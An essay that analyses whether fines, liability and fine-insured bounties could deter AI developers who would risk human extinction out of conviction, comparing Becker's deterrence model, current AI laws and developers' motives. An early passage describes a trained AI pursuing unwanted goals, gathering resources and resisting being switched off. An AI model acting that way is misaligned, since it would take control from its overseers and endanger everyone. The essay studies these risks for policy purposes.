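# Whether Deterrence Can Stop Developers Who Would Risk Human Extinction out of Conviction

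## What deterrence is and what it assumes about people

Deterrence means getting someone not to do something by making them expect that doing it would leave them worse off, or achieve less, than not doing it. Governments use it against burglars and tax evaders, and nuclear powers use it against one another. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a guide from the US National Institute of Justice, describes deterrence as a theory of choice in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against its drawbacks. Several proposals would apply the same idea to companies that develop dangerous artificial intelligence (AI), through fines, liability, prison terms or a fine-insured bounty. Under such a bounty, the developer's fine goes to whoever proves the offence, and insurance guarantees that it is paid.

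These proposals assume that the developer weighs possible losses against gains. Suppose two developers are about to train AI systems that the law forbids, and both face the same fine with the same chance of having to pay it. One is doing it for money, while the other believes the system will be good for the universe and accepts some risk that it kills everyone. The second is a committed developer, meaning someone who builds advanced AI at least partly because they believe it is morally right, and who would give up money to do so. A large enough fine should stop the first developer. It is much less clear that any fine or other threat would stop the second, and if none would, the law must instead make the project impossible.

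The system at issue is a superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across nearly all tasks. Some researchers think it could cause human extinction. Their reasoning is roughly that engineers train such a system instead of writing out its goals line by line, and training can leave it with goals they did not want. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people switching the system off. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of a system that aggressively optimises for mining coal. A coal company might profit from it for a while, but with enough resources and control the system could go on mining to a destructive degree, harming the company's owners along with everyone else. People could not easily regain control from a more capable system, and they might die as a side effect of its pursuit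 of its goal.

### Becker's rule

The standard account of how a fine works comes from the economist Gary Becker, who published it in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of that paper, Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (its value to them, averaged over the ways it might turn out) exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. Criminals, on this view, have much the same basic motives as other people and differ in their costs and benefits. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

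p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, Y is what the offence brings in, and U converts money into how much the person cares about it. For someone who is neutral about risk, the expression shrinks to Y − pf. The quantity pf is the expected penalty: the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the authorities impose it and carry it out. If Y stands for the gain over the best lawful alternative, the rule is that the expected penalty deters the offence when it exceeds the gain.

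*The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker's (1992) Nobel lecture, traces the idea to a day when Becker was driving to Columbia University to examine a student and running late. Becker weighed the chance of a ticket and the size of the penalty against the price of a parking lot, parked illegally on the street, and got no ticket. Suppose the lot cost $10, a ticket cost $60 and wardens ticketed one illegally parked car in ten. The expected penalty is then $6, less than the $10 saved, so the driver parks on the street. If the city doubles the fine or the patrols, the expected penalty rises to $12 and the driver pays for the lot.

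Doubling the fine deters a driver as much as doubling the chance of conviction only if the driver is neutral about risk. Becker shows that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction, while people who dislike it respond more to a heavier punishment. Raising the chance of conviction takes more patrols, which are expensive, whereas raising the fine costs almost nothing. If all offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would therefore be a huge fine with a tiny chance of conviction. Becker thought that real offenders mostly liked risk, because the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect in two early statistical comparisons of American states.

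Those comparisons are weak evidence. Nagin's review of the research, *Deterrence*, points out that studies from that period could not show whether punishment was changing the crime rate or the crime rate was changing punishment. Better studies since then point in a similar direction, though they show that deterrence comes mainly from the certainty of being caught and that making an already long sentence longer adds little. In Richmond, Virginia, much harsher federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. But under California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious felony, arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one.

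Becker's rule works fairly well for developers who build for money, even those who would hate to see humanity die out. AI Impacts describes a person who must either deploy the largest model so far or call off the project, and who sees a 1 percent chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career. If calling off the project would end their career, and that loss counts as 1, then a 1 percent chance of losing something worth less than 10 is an expected loss of less than 0.1, so they go ahead. Nearly all the harm they risk would fall on other people, and their calculation leaves it out. An expected penalty as bad for them as losing their career would reverse the decision without changing what they value.

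### What the rule needs from the person it threatens

An expected penalty changes what people do only if they know about the threat, believe the authorities will carry it out, fear losing what the penalty would take away, and can still choose to act differently. Ordinary offenders often fail to meet at least one of these conditions, which is partly why tougher laws so often deter less crime than expected.

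Knowledge of the rules is the easiest of deterrence's assumptions to satisfy. Robinson and Darley argue in *Does Criminal Law Deter?* (2004) that potential offenders often do not know the legal rules, but a company with a legal department has no excuse for not knowing them. Even so, awareness does not guarantee deterrence. Nagin reports a survey in which young American men, on reaching the age at which adult courts would try them, raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points on average. The researcher found no convincing evidence that they offended less.

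People's belief that they will be punished depends heavily on how often punishment actually follows. In an appendix, Robinson and Darley compare about 25.5 million offences in the United States around the year 2000, most of them thefts, with some 330,000 convictions, a rate of 1.3 percent. At that rate, the penalty under Becker's rule would have to be about 77 times the gain. (The state figures cover only felony convictions, so the true chance of being convicted of something was probably higher.) For murder, courts convicted someone in roughly two thirds of the cases known to the police, so a penalty one and a half times the gain would be enough. Training a very large AI system takes staff, money and a great deal of hardware, which ought to make it easier to detect than a burglary. But after detection, a court must still convict the developer and someone must still collect the penalty.

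Faris (2025), in *Tailoring Deterrence*, a study of nuclear strategy, argues that people assign value by their own opinions and that no universal rule governs how they weigh costs, benefits and risks. Faris criticizes the doctrine of "assured destruction", under which Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary in the 1960s, held that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to destroy 20 to 25 percent of its population and half its industry. The doctrine assumed that any rational opponent would weigh the costs and benefits in the same way. Yet in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet and Cuban leaders disagreed about whether it was reasonable to use nuclear weapons against the United States, even though they shared a socialist ideology. An opponent moved by religion may consider offending God by giving way worse than anything the United States could inflict.

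These cases involve governments in conflict, so they do not show how a company director would behave. They do show that a threat can seem enormous to the person who makes it and small to the person who receives it. Much of what ordinary people fear from an arrest is social. Nagin suggests that the censure of friends and family and the loss of standing may hurt far more than the formal penalty. A developer whose friends all share the same convictions might lose no standing with them, and could even gain some.

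The last requirement, being able to choose otherwise, can fail in two ways. First, Robinson and Darley note that situational, social and chemical factors frequently stop offenders from using what they know about the law. A developer planning a project over several years is unlikely to have that problem. Second, refraining can look as bad as the punishment. Faris describes Japan's leaders in 1941 as convinced that American measures already under way would cause their country's collapse with or without a war. Attacking Pearl Harbor was a great risk, but they saw it as the more honourable option. A threat of ruin does little to deter people who expect ruin if they hold back. A developer who thinks that humanity is lost without superintelligence, or that a worse rival will build it regardless, is in a similar position.

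So conviction mainly undermines the condition of fear, and sometimes the condition of choice. Committed developers can understand a statute as well as anyone, and most of them probably expect courts to enforce it. But Faris draws on biblical stories in which the true believer should not be deterred by a stronger enemy because God will give him victory, and a developer with similar secular confidence might not expect to be punished.

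None of this refutes Becker, who never claimed that people care only about money. The Y in the formula is income "monetary plus psychic", and Becker's Nobel lecture says the approach covers altruistic, loyal and spiteful people as well as selfish ones. It adds that many people refrain from profitable crimes that nobody would detect, because their ethics forbid it. If conscience can stop a person from committing a profitable crime, it can presumably also lead a person to commit an unprofitable one. The formula can therefore count a moral gain alongside profit, though how large a fine would outweigh that gain is a separate question.

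### Punishment, denial and prevention

Deterrence can change either side of Becker's comparison. Deterrence by punishment imposes a cost after the act, such as a fine or prison. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, so that it is not worth trying. Prevention makes the act impossible, whatever the person wants or expects. On the street where Becker parked, a ticket is punishment. A warden who moves every car on within a minute is using denial, because drivers can still pull in but gain nothing by it. A row of bollards is prevention, because drivers cannot pull in at all.

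Military writers use "denial" for both of the last two, and Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, traces this confusion to two schools of thought. The coercion school, which developed around nuclear weapons, uses denial to change an adversary's mind. The control school, which began with naval strategy, uses it to take away an adversary's freedom of action, which is useful even if the adversary's mind never changes. Zilincik gives the example of a society that makes itself resilient to terrorism. The terrorists can still do whatever they want, but they achieve less by it. This is denial in the coercion school's sense, which is how the word is used here, while removing the freedom to act counts as prevention. Deterrence by denial usually has to be visible, because an obstacle can deter people only if they know about it, but prevention works just as well in secret.

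Prison belongs in two of these categories. It deters people who fear being sent there, and it prevents crime because people behind bars cannot commit most crimes. Criminologists call the second effect incapacitation. It makes the evidence on deterrence hard to interpret, since crime may fall after a tougher law just because more offenders are locked up. Robinson and Darley accept that having a criminal justice system deters crime. But in the few studies that separate deterrence from incapacitation, they find that changing the rules to deter more has minor and unpredictable effects.

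### Deterring one person and deterring many

Becker's paper starts with a single offender, who has their own chance of conviction, punishment and circumstances. It then adds everyone together and, for simplicity, uses averages. Averages are appropriate for most crimes, because a city wants fewer burglaries and it matters little which burglars stop. Catching and punishing people is expensive, so Becker looked for the number of offences that minimises the total cost to society, which need not be zero. If deterrence were the only aim, Becker observes, the state could raise the chance of conviction close to 1, set punishments above the offender's gain, and reduce offences "almost at will".

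That last step requires that, for each person, some punishment outweighs the gain. An average can hide the people for whom no punishment does. California's three-strikes law did reduce arrests in a group by 20 percent, but many people in that group may not have changed their behaviour at all.

When extinction is at stake, the people whom deterrence fails to stop matter more than its average effect. Imagine ten developers, each with a project that carries an independent 10 percent chance of ending humanity. If all ten go ahead, the chance that at least one project ends humanity is about 65 percent. A threat that stops nine of them reduces the risk to 10 percent. That is a large gain in safety, but no government would knowingly accept the remaining risk from a power station. The remaining developer is also more likely to be committed than the others were, because a fine tends to stop the people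 who build for money first.

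## How a fine-insured bounty is meant to stop AI developers

A fine-insured bounty should raise both parts of Becker's expected penalty. The reward gives many people a reason to look for offences, which makes conviction more likely, and the insurance guarantees payment of even a very large fine. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the scheme as a reform of criminal law in general in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Police officers and prosecutors can quietly ignore crimes they would rather not pursue, including one another's. Hanson wanted to end that by letting anyone earn a cash reward for proving a crime.

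Under Hanson's plan, everyone would have to carry at least a few million dollars of insurance against legal penalties. Courts would punish every crime with a fine except going uninsured, which would still need some other punishment. Private bounty hunters would gather the evidence, argue the case at their own expense and earn a bounty only if they won. Hanson does not claim that the parts of his plan are original. According to Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties*, Becker and another economist, George Stigler, suggested in 1974 that enforcers should keep the fines they collect, because they would then have no reason to accept a bribe smaller than the fine.

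The earliest work on AI in that history's bibliography is Andrew Quinn's blog post *AI Bounties Revisited* (2022). Extinction Bounties, a pseudonymous website, offers a much more detailed proposal. It would apply Hanson's scheme only to research that could end humanity, such as training a new frontier model (one at the limit of what AI can do), and would leave ordinary crime to the police.

### How the bounty and the insurance work

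A law defines the offence and sets the fine. Anyone in the world may then collect evidence and submit it. If a court convicts, the fine goes to the person who proved the case, and an insurer pays whatever the offender cannot.

Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* uses littering as an example. Suppose anyone who drops a candy wrapper must pay $1,000 to the first person who reports it. A single catch would pay for a $50 camera many times over, so people would install cameras wherever they expected litter, and litterers would not feel safe even on an empty street. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* points out that in an AI project, any colleague, intern or boss could collect the bounty.

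The essays differ on how much the hunter receives. *The Goal* gives the hunter the whole fine, while an example elsewhere on the site gives the hunter $10 million out of $50 million. If the hunter receives the whole fine, offenders can report themselves and get their money back. Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* mostly favours self-reporting, because it exposes offences sooner and leaves the offender with a record that would shut them out of the industry. But a developer who wanted to go on building could have a friend claim each bounty and return the money. If the friend always reported first, the developer would lose little more than the legal fees. Paying hunters only part of the fine closes most of this loophole.

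### How premiums make suspicion expensive

An insurer can afford to cover a $1,000 fine for $10 a year only if fewer than 1 percent of its customers incur it. If illegal AI development carries a $1 million fine, the premium an insurer needs to break even rises by $10,000 for each percentage point in its estimate of a client's chance of conviction. If it puts a researcher's chance at 25 percent, the researcher would pay at least $250,000 a year. In effect, the client pays Becker's expected penalty in advance, and the amount depends on the insurer's opinion instead of a verdict.

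Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* tells a short story about how a fine-insured bounty might work. A scientist, Dr. Lee, has a job offer from a farming company, but an insurer would charge a quarter of her pay to cover her in the job. The insurer has bought a drone photograph and an invoice from an informant, which suggest that the company is cutting corners on safety. This evidence is too weak to win a case, but the insurer can use it to set her premium. Other recruits face the same problem, so nobody will take the jobs, and the company files for bankruptcy three months later.

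Insurers would also charge clients less if they share their access logs or accept monitoring. The clients who refuse would increasingly be people with something to hide, so their premiums would rise further. If an insurer dropped a client, bounty hunters would take notice, according to Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?*

Insurance could defeat the purpose of the fine, since an insured offender does not have to pay it. Hanson leaves insurers and their clients to settle this by contract. A client could agree to pay part of any fine, to let the insurer restrict what they do, or even to go to prison if convicted. Insurers have good reason to insist on such terms, because otherwise they bear the whole loss. These terms do not bind somebody who never buys a policy, so deterrence depends heavily on whether insurance is compulsory.

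### How large the fine should be

In a follow-up post on Overcoming Bias, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson sets the fine at the crime's harm to society divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. If a crime does $10,000 of harm and hunters catch half of all offenders, the fine is $20,000 plus enforcement costs. A fine like this works as a price, so someone who gains more from the crime than everyone else loses could pay and go ahead.

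The formula gives absurd results for human extinction. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* takes $10 million as a round figure for the value that US agencies place on preventing one death. It multiplies this by the 8.2 billion people alive and by the chance that a project kills them all:

| Chance of extinction | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $82 billion |
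| 1 in 10,000 | $8.2 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $820 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | $8.2 quadrillion |

The last figure is roughly 70 times the world's annual economic output, and the calculation gives no value to future generations. Extinction Bounties accepts that nobody could credibly impose such sums, even on a company.

Hanson's fine is meant to make offenders take the harm into account. Extinction Bounties aims to stop them, so the expected penalty only has to exceed what they would gain. It argues that a far smaller fine would do this, and suggests about $1 million. People who can build frontier AI have many other ways to earn a good living. They also cannot commit the offence on impulse, since it takes years of education and a series of deliberate career choices to get there. A talented teenager who knew that the job would probably bankrupt them within weeks would choose another one.

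A single $1 million fine would not always exceed what a developer gains from the work. Some AI researchers earn more than that in a year, and a well-funded group might treat the fine as the price of several more months of work. *Extinction Bounties* therefore allows hunters to bring a new case for each period in which the work continues. In the extreme, this could mean fines of $1 million per person per day, or $1 billion a day for a laboratory with 1,000 staff.

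Fines that grow this quickly would soon exceed almost anyone's wealth. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes that the authorities take what the offender owns, including their house, and then send them to jail. AI developers are well paid and can often work remotely, so they might pay off the rest from jail, though it seems unwise to give a convicted AI developer a computer and an internet connection. Hanson would avoid most such cases by making insurance compulsory. Extinction Bounties is undecided, partly because it expects that researchers careful enough to hold down a professional job would buy insurance anyway. That may be true of people who fear breaking the law by accident, but someone who plans to break it has much less reason to buy a policy, and the main threat to them is jail.

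### How these sums compare with current law

California and New York have set maximum fines close to the $1 million that Extinction Bounties suggests, though for much lesser offences. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

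The leading developers take in tens of billions of dollars a year. The table shows how long a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take to bring in the amount of each fine.

| Fine | Maximum for this company | Revenue needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | about 10 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | about 30 minutes |
| European Union | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
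| Extinction Bounties, 1,000 staff for one day | $1 billion | 7 days |

The American fines are too small to change such a company's decision to train a model, although bad publicity might change it. The company could survive the European maximum, though it would hurt. Only the daily fine would make the work unaffordable, because the company would owe a week's revenue for every day it continued.

A more basic difference is that none of the three laws forbids training a frontier model. They punish failures such as not publishing required safety information, not reporting a serious incident or, in Europe, not assessing and reducing the largest risks. A developer could obey all of them and still build a superintelligence. Extinction Bounties would need a legislature to make the training itself an offence, which larger fines under the existing laws would not do.

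### Bribes, false tips and excessive caution

Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* discusses the scheme's weaknesses, starting with bribery. If a hunter discovers a secret project with a $50 million fine and a $10 million bounty, the laboratory could offer the hunter $15 million to keep quiet, and both would be better off.

Hanson thinks such deals are harder to make than they look, because the hunter cannot promise that nobody else will find the same evidence, may be bluffing or secretly recording the conversation, and can always come back for more money. He would still ban these deals, and most contact between hunters and insurers, where the fine is more than about three times the bounty. But under the ban, a hunter who saw a crime coming could no longer sell the insurer a warning, and would do best to wait until the crime had happened and then claim the bounty. That may be tolerable for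 burglary, but once a laboratory has finished training a dangerous model, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

The alternative is to set the bounty close to the fine, which Hanson says in Overcoming Bias' *Expand Bounty Hunting* would avoid many problems. This would leave little room for a bribe that benefits both the offender and the bounty hunter. But it would also let offenders recover their fines by reporting themselves, and it might not stop bribery in this case, because a developer who fears prison or the end of the project as well as the fine would pay more than the fine for silence.

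The main protection against false accusations is that hunters earn nothing unless a court convicts, so a baseless claim wastes their time and money. Hanson adds that enforcers should be liable for any harm they cause. These safeguards work reasonably well in court, but not against false evidence that raises a company's premiums. In the story about Dr. Lee, the informant sells evidence to an insurer, and the company collapses without a trial. A rival could presumably do the same with misleading evidence. Insurers would try to check the evidence they bought, since setting the wrong price loses them customers, but the accused company would have no hearing where it could respond.

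*Extinction Bounties* says that excessive caution may be the biggest concern. If fines are huge and the offence is vague, researchers may avoid anything near it, including work that would make AI safer. Its general solution is to draft the law carefully, yet *The Goal* suggests that the definition of the offence should probably stay "a little fuzzy". Existing models would be lawful, but training a more powerful one probably would not. A vague offence also makes insurance harder to price. Hanson similarly warns about making people liable too easily, and accepts that the danger grows when the law is fully enforced and insurers can pay large sums.

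Nobody has tried the full scheme. Extinction Bounties' *Next Steps* proposes running small pilots in other fields before applying it to AI. Applying it to AI would also need some international cooperation, since a developer could otherwise move to a country without the law.

### What the scheme needs from insurers, researchers and founders

Insurers must be able to pay the fines and to judge which clients are likely to offend. Aviation gives some reason for optimism. *The Forward* notes that insurers have long refused to cover airlines that fail to meet maintenance and training standards, and credits this pressure with helping to make flying safer. But airlines also want to avoid crashes, so their interests mostly match their insurers'. By contrast, an insurer dealing with a secret AI project would be trying to predict a deliberate crime that its client is hiding.

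The fines in a fine-insured bounty are easier to insure than damages for an AI disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks of frontier AI, which is a problem for schemes that make developers pay after a disaster. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil says that no plausible policy would cover a million deaths and that nobody can sue after extinction. A fine-insured bounty largely avoids both problems, because the court imposes a known fine before anything has gone wrong. Daily fines could still make the total unmanageable, so an insurer would probably cap its policies or cancel them after a first conviction. The offender would then have to pay any further fines alone.

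The scheme looks most promising against ordinary researchers. Extinction Bounties describes them as clever, conscientious and employable elsewhere, with homes and careers to lose. A $1 million fine would ruin most of them, and any of them might prefer to collect the bounty. There is good evidence that employees will inform for money. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has paid almost $2 billion to nearly 400 insiders since 2011. One of them received $279 million in 2023 for a tip that helped to uncover bribery at Ericsson, a telecoms company. Michael Bawduniak received about $266 million under a separate law against defrauding the government, for exposing payments that steered doctors towards drugs made by Biogen, Bawduniak's former employer.

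These cases are less encouraging about deterrence. Biogen made the payments even though the law already rewarded informants. Bawduniak spent seven years documenting the payments, and a laboratory might finish training a dangerous model in a small fraction of that time.

Founders have more money, and often more reason to carry on. Someone with $10 billion could pay a personal fine of $1 million a day for 27 years. If they also had to pay the same fine for each of 1,000 employees, the money would run out in ten days, and investors would probably have left before that. *The Gist* claims that no rational person takes a risk when they are likely to lose far more than they gain. Daily fines would make the likely loss far larger than the gain for a founder who builds for profit, but not necessarily for one who builds out of conviction.

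### Whether Extinction Bounties answers the objection from conviction

Extinction Bounties' *Background Assumptions about Frontier AI Development* accepts that many people sincerely believe in a moral duty to create AI and end humanity, and that they have good philosophical arguments. Extinction Bounties' *Modern Proponents of Anti-Humanity Thought* collects public statements of such views, including one by the biologist Michael Levin welcoming the prospect of intelligent, creative agents replacing humanity. Yet in its political case for the scheme, Extinction Bounties claims that "nobody wants global extinction".

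*Background Assumptions* holds that developers who would risk human extinction out of conviction must first persuade far more than 99 percent of humankind, and that nobody may act alone before then. This is an argument that the law would be justified in stopping them. It does not try to change their minds, and it gives no reason to think that a fine would stop them.

*The Goal* comes closest to an answer. It acknowledges that some developers might see gambling with humanity as "the morally imperative option", and replies that fines matched to the expected harm would make these developers bear the risk they impose on others. But Extinction Bounties elsewhere rejects those fines, which run up to $8.2 quadrillion, as far too large. The argument for the $1 million fine that replaces them is about people choosing between careers, and does not address someone who would give up a career for the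 project.

Extinction Bounties' *The "you can't stop progress" fallacy* replies more generally that people do less research when it becomes more expensive, and that governments can raise the fines if people still do too much. This is probably right about the total amount of research, but a higher fine won't deter someone who has already accepted losing everything.

None of these essays explains why a fine would deter a committed developer. *Extinction Bounties* could reply that the fine does not have to, because such a developer still needs investors, staff and perhaps an insurer, and most of them will not share the conviction. *The Goal* itself doubts that anyone could build superhuman AI alone. If this worked, the fine would deter the people around the founder but not the founder, who would look for replacements.

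## What it means to risk extinction out of conviction

Whether anything would stop a committed founder depends on what the founder believes, and the beliefs of people who build dangerous AI vary widely. Some would welcome AI replacing humanity. Others would hate to see humanity die out but accept the risk for the sake of an enormous good. Some build it only because they expect that worse people will build it first if they don't. Others think the risk is negligible, and a few might want humanity destroyed.

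The simplest way to tell these five positions apart is to ask what news would make a developer who holds each one stop. Suppose the developer is a month from finishing a superintelligence and learns, beyond doubt, one of the facts at the top of this table.

| Developer's position | It will kill everyone, then flourish | It will kill everyone and feel nothing | Every rival has stopped for good |
|---|---|---|---|
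| Welcomes replacement by AI | Continues | Depends on what they value in a successor | Continues |
| Accepts a chance of extinction for an enormous good | Stops | Stops | Probably continues |
| Builds because worse people would build first | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Believes the risk is negligible | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Wants humanity destroyed | Continues | Continues | Continues |

A developer who claims to be gambling, but would carry on after learning that everyone will die, welcomes humanity's replacement. Real developers never have this certainty, and many of them probably hold a mixture of these views.

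### Welcoming replacement by AI

Successionism is the view that AI may or should replace humanity, and that human extinction in the process is acceptable. One prominent defender is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards) and a winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He told Jacobin that biological extinction was not the point, because human consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

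In a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price called Sutton and like-minded people "cheerful apocalyptics". Price was used to dividing AI leaders into optimists, who thought they could align AI with human interests, and "doomers", who wanted to stop AI before it killed everyone. Sutton fitted neither group. Landymore recounts in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton compared creating AI to having a child and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn the child off. Sutton said extinction would be OK if humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could".

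That answer is conditional, since Sutton would presumably object to a successor that made the universe worse. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses traits that would make AI an acceptable successor, including consciousness, individuality (being many distinct minds instead of one), and an interest in art and philosophy. A successionist who requires these traits might stop on learning that the AI would not have them.

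Other successionists have different conditions. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Samuel (2026) reports for Vox that Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, and writes that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". An AI could be extremely intelligent without feeling anything, so learning that it lacked consciousness might not trouble Verdon.

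The evidence about Google co-founder Larry Page is second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Part of this story comes from Musk, who later competed with Google, and Tegmark campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so neither is a neutral witness.

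Successionism has an audience inside the companies. Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "worthy successor" to humanity, as did people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A former congressman wanted AI to remain a tool, but the organiser, Daniel Faggella, told him that most people in the room disagreed. Some of the company staff may have come out of curiosity.

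In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) thinks the word "successionism" misleads people because many in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but want transformed humans, perhaps with their minds uploaded to computers, to replace the biological species. This distinction matters for deterrence because someone who hopes to be uploaded has a personal stake in the AI doing what its builders want, whereas a successionist in Sutton's sense can accept having no place in the future.

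Successionists would hate to lose the successor, so a threat to the project should worry them more than a threat to their savings. They can also change their minds about whether a successor is worth having. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes "I used to believe this" and now argues against the view, though Shapiro is a commentator and had no laboratory to give up.

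### Accepting a chance of extinction for an enormous good

Most people accept some risk for a large enough benefit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of AI wiping out humanity that a person would accept. His own is 2 percent, because he thinks other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. If he came to believe that the risk was well above 2 percent, he would presumably want to halt AI development.

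Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying a limit on acceptable risk to one product at a time. If each new model carries a 2 percent risk of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases is slightly less than half (0.98 to the power of 35). Häggström also compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, though the driver, unlike the company head, asks the passengers first.

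Others reject the idea that imposing a risk of death on people is enough to condemn a project. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people impose such a risk on one another whenever they drive to work. And if only people alive today count, building a superintelligence can look very attractive. Someone with 40 years left to live might think it would either kill everyone at once or give everyone 1,000 healthy years. At even odds, building it offers them 500 expected years instead of 40, and by that measure they would go ahead at any risk below 96 percent.

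These gamblers want the cure for ageing or the flourishing civilisation, and they would get neither if humanity went extinct. They might stop if they learned that the risk was higher than they thought or the benefit smaller, or that waiting would bring the same benefit more safely. In the example above, a five-year delay that cut the risk from 50 to 10 percent would be well worth it for anyone likely to survive the delay.

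Several people inside the companies have given numerical estimates of the danger. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed a colleague who had resigned in protest. He estimated a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The table adds other figures from that article and an older figure from If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*.

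| Person | Role | What might happen | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | Human extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Elon Musk | Founder, xAI | AI catastrophe | As high as 20% |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder, Google DeepMind | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |

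Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same month, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Private estimates may be higher. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Jacob Coxon, the colleague Hubinger backed, wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press.

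These numbers measure how large people think the risk is, not how much risk they would accept, so none of them is a Faust parameter. Someone who puts the risk above 10 percent might join a laboratory to reduce it, to beat a rival or to pursue a benefit they think is worth the danger. But people who give such estimates can't plead ignorance of the risk. Anyone who shares Aaronson's limit and Hubinger's estimate already has a reason to stop, because the estimate exceeds the limit.

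### Building because worse people would build first

Conditional conviction is the belief that building superintelligence is right only because others will build it anyway. People with this belief want the most responsible developer to build it first, and many would prefer that nobody did. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of Parliament that company heads are scared of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but generally do not believe that anything can (transcript on openparliament.ca). Developers with this belief would stop only if they learned that their rivals had stopped or could not continue. Krueger suggests cutting off everyone's supply of the chips that large AI systems need.

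Musk is a difficult case because his motive may have changed. According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), he first became interested in AI as a way to fight Page's successionism. In October 2026, however, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) describes how many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humanity. The post is ambiguous and proves little, but if Musk now shares the successionists' view, news that his rivals had stopped would no longer be enough to make him stop.

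### Believing the risk is negligible

Some developers would never knowingly risk human extinction but do not believe their work does. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, comes close to this position. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which he wrote with Richards and Lajoie, treats extinction by AI as a distant prospect that may distract people from the harm AI does today. Someone who thinks this way wants roughly what other technologists want, such as useful products or scientific discoveries. Evidence that the danger is real should stop them. Until they see it, they will regard a ban as a mistake, but they have no moral reason to ignore a ruinous fine.

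Surveys suggest that few researchers consider the risk negligible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

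A later survey that seems to contradict this allowed each person only one answer. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what most worried them about AI, and only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and a near certainty of mass disinformation could easily name disinformation.

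### Wanting humanity destroyed

An engineer might think humanity deserves to die for what it has done to other species, and join an AI project to bring this about. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which the desire to kill everyone becomes more common. In it, some people want to punish humanity for genocide or environmental damage, some want to end human suffering, and others see killing everyone as the ultimate display of power.

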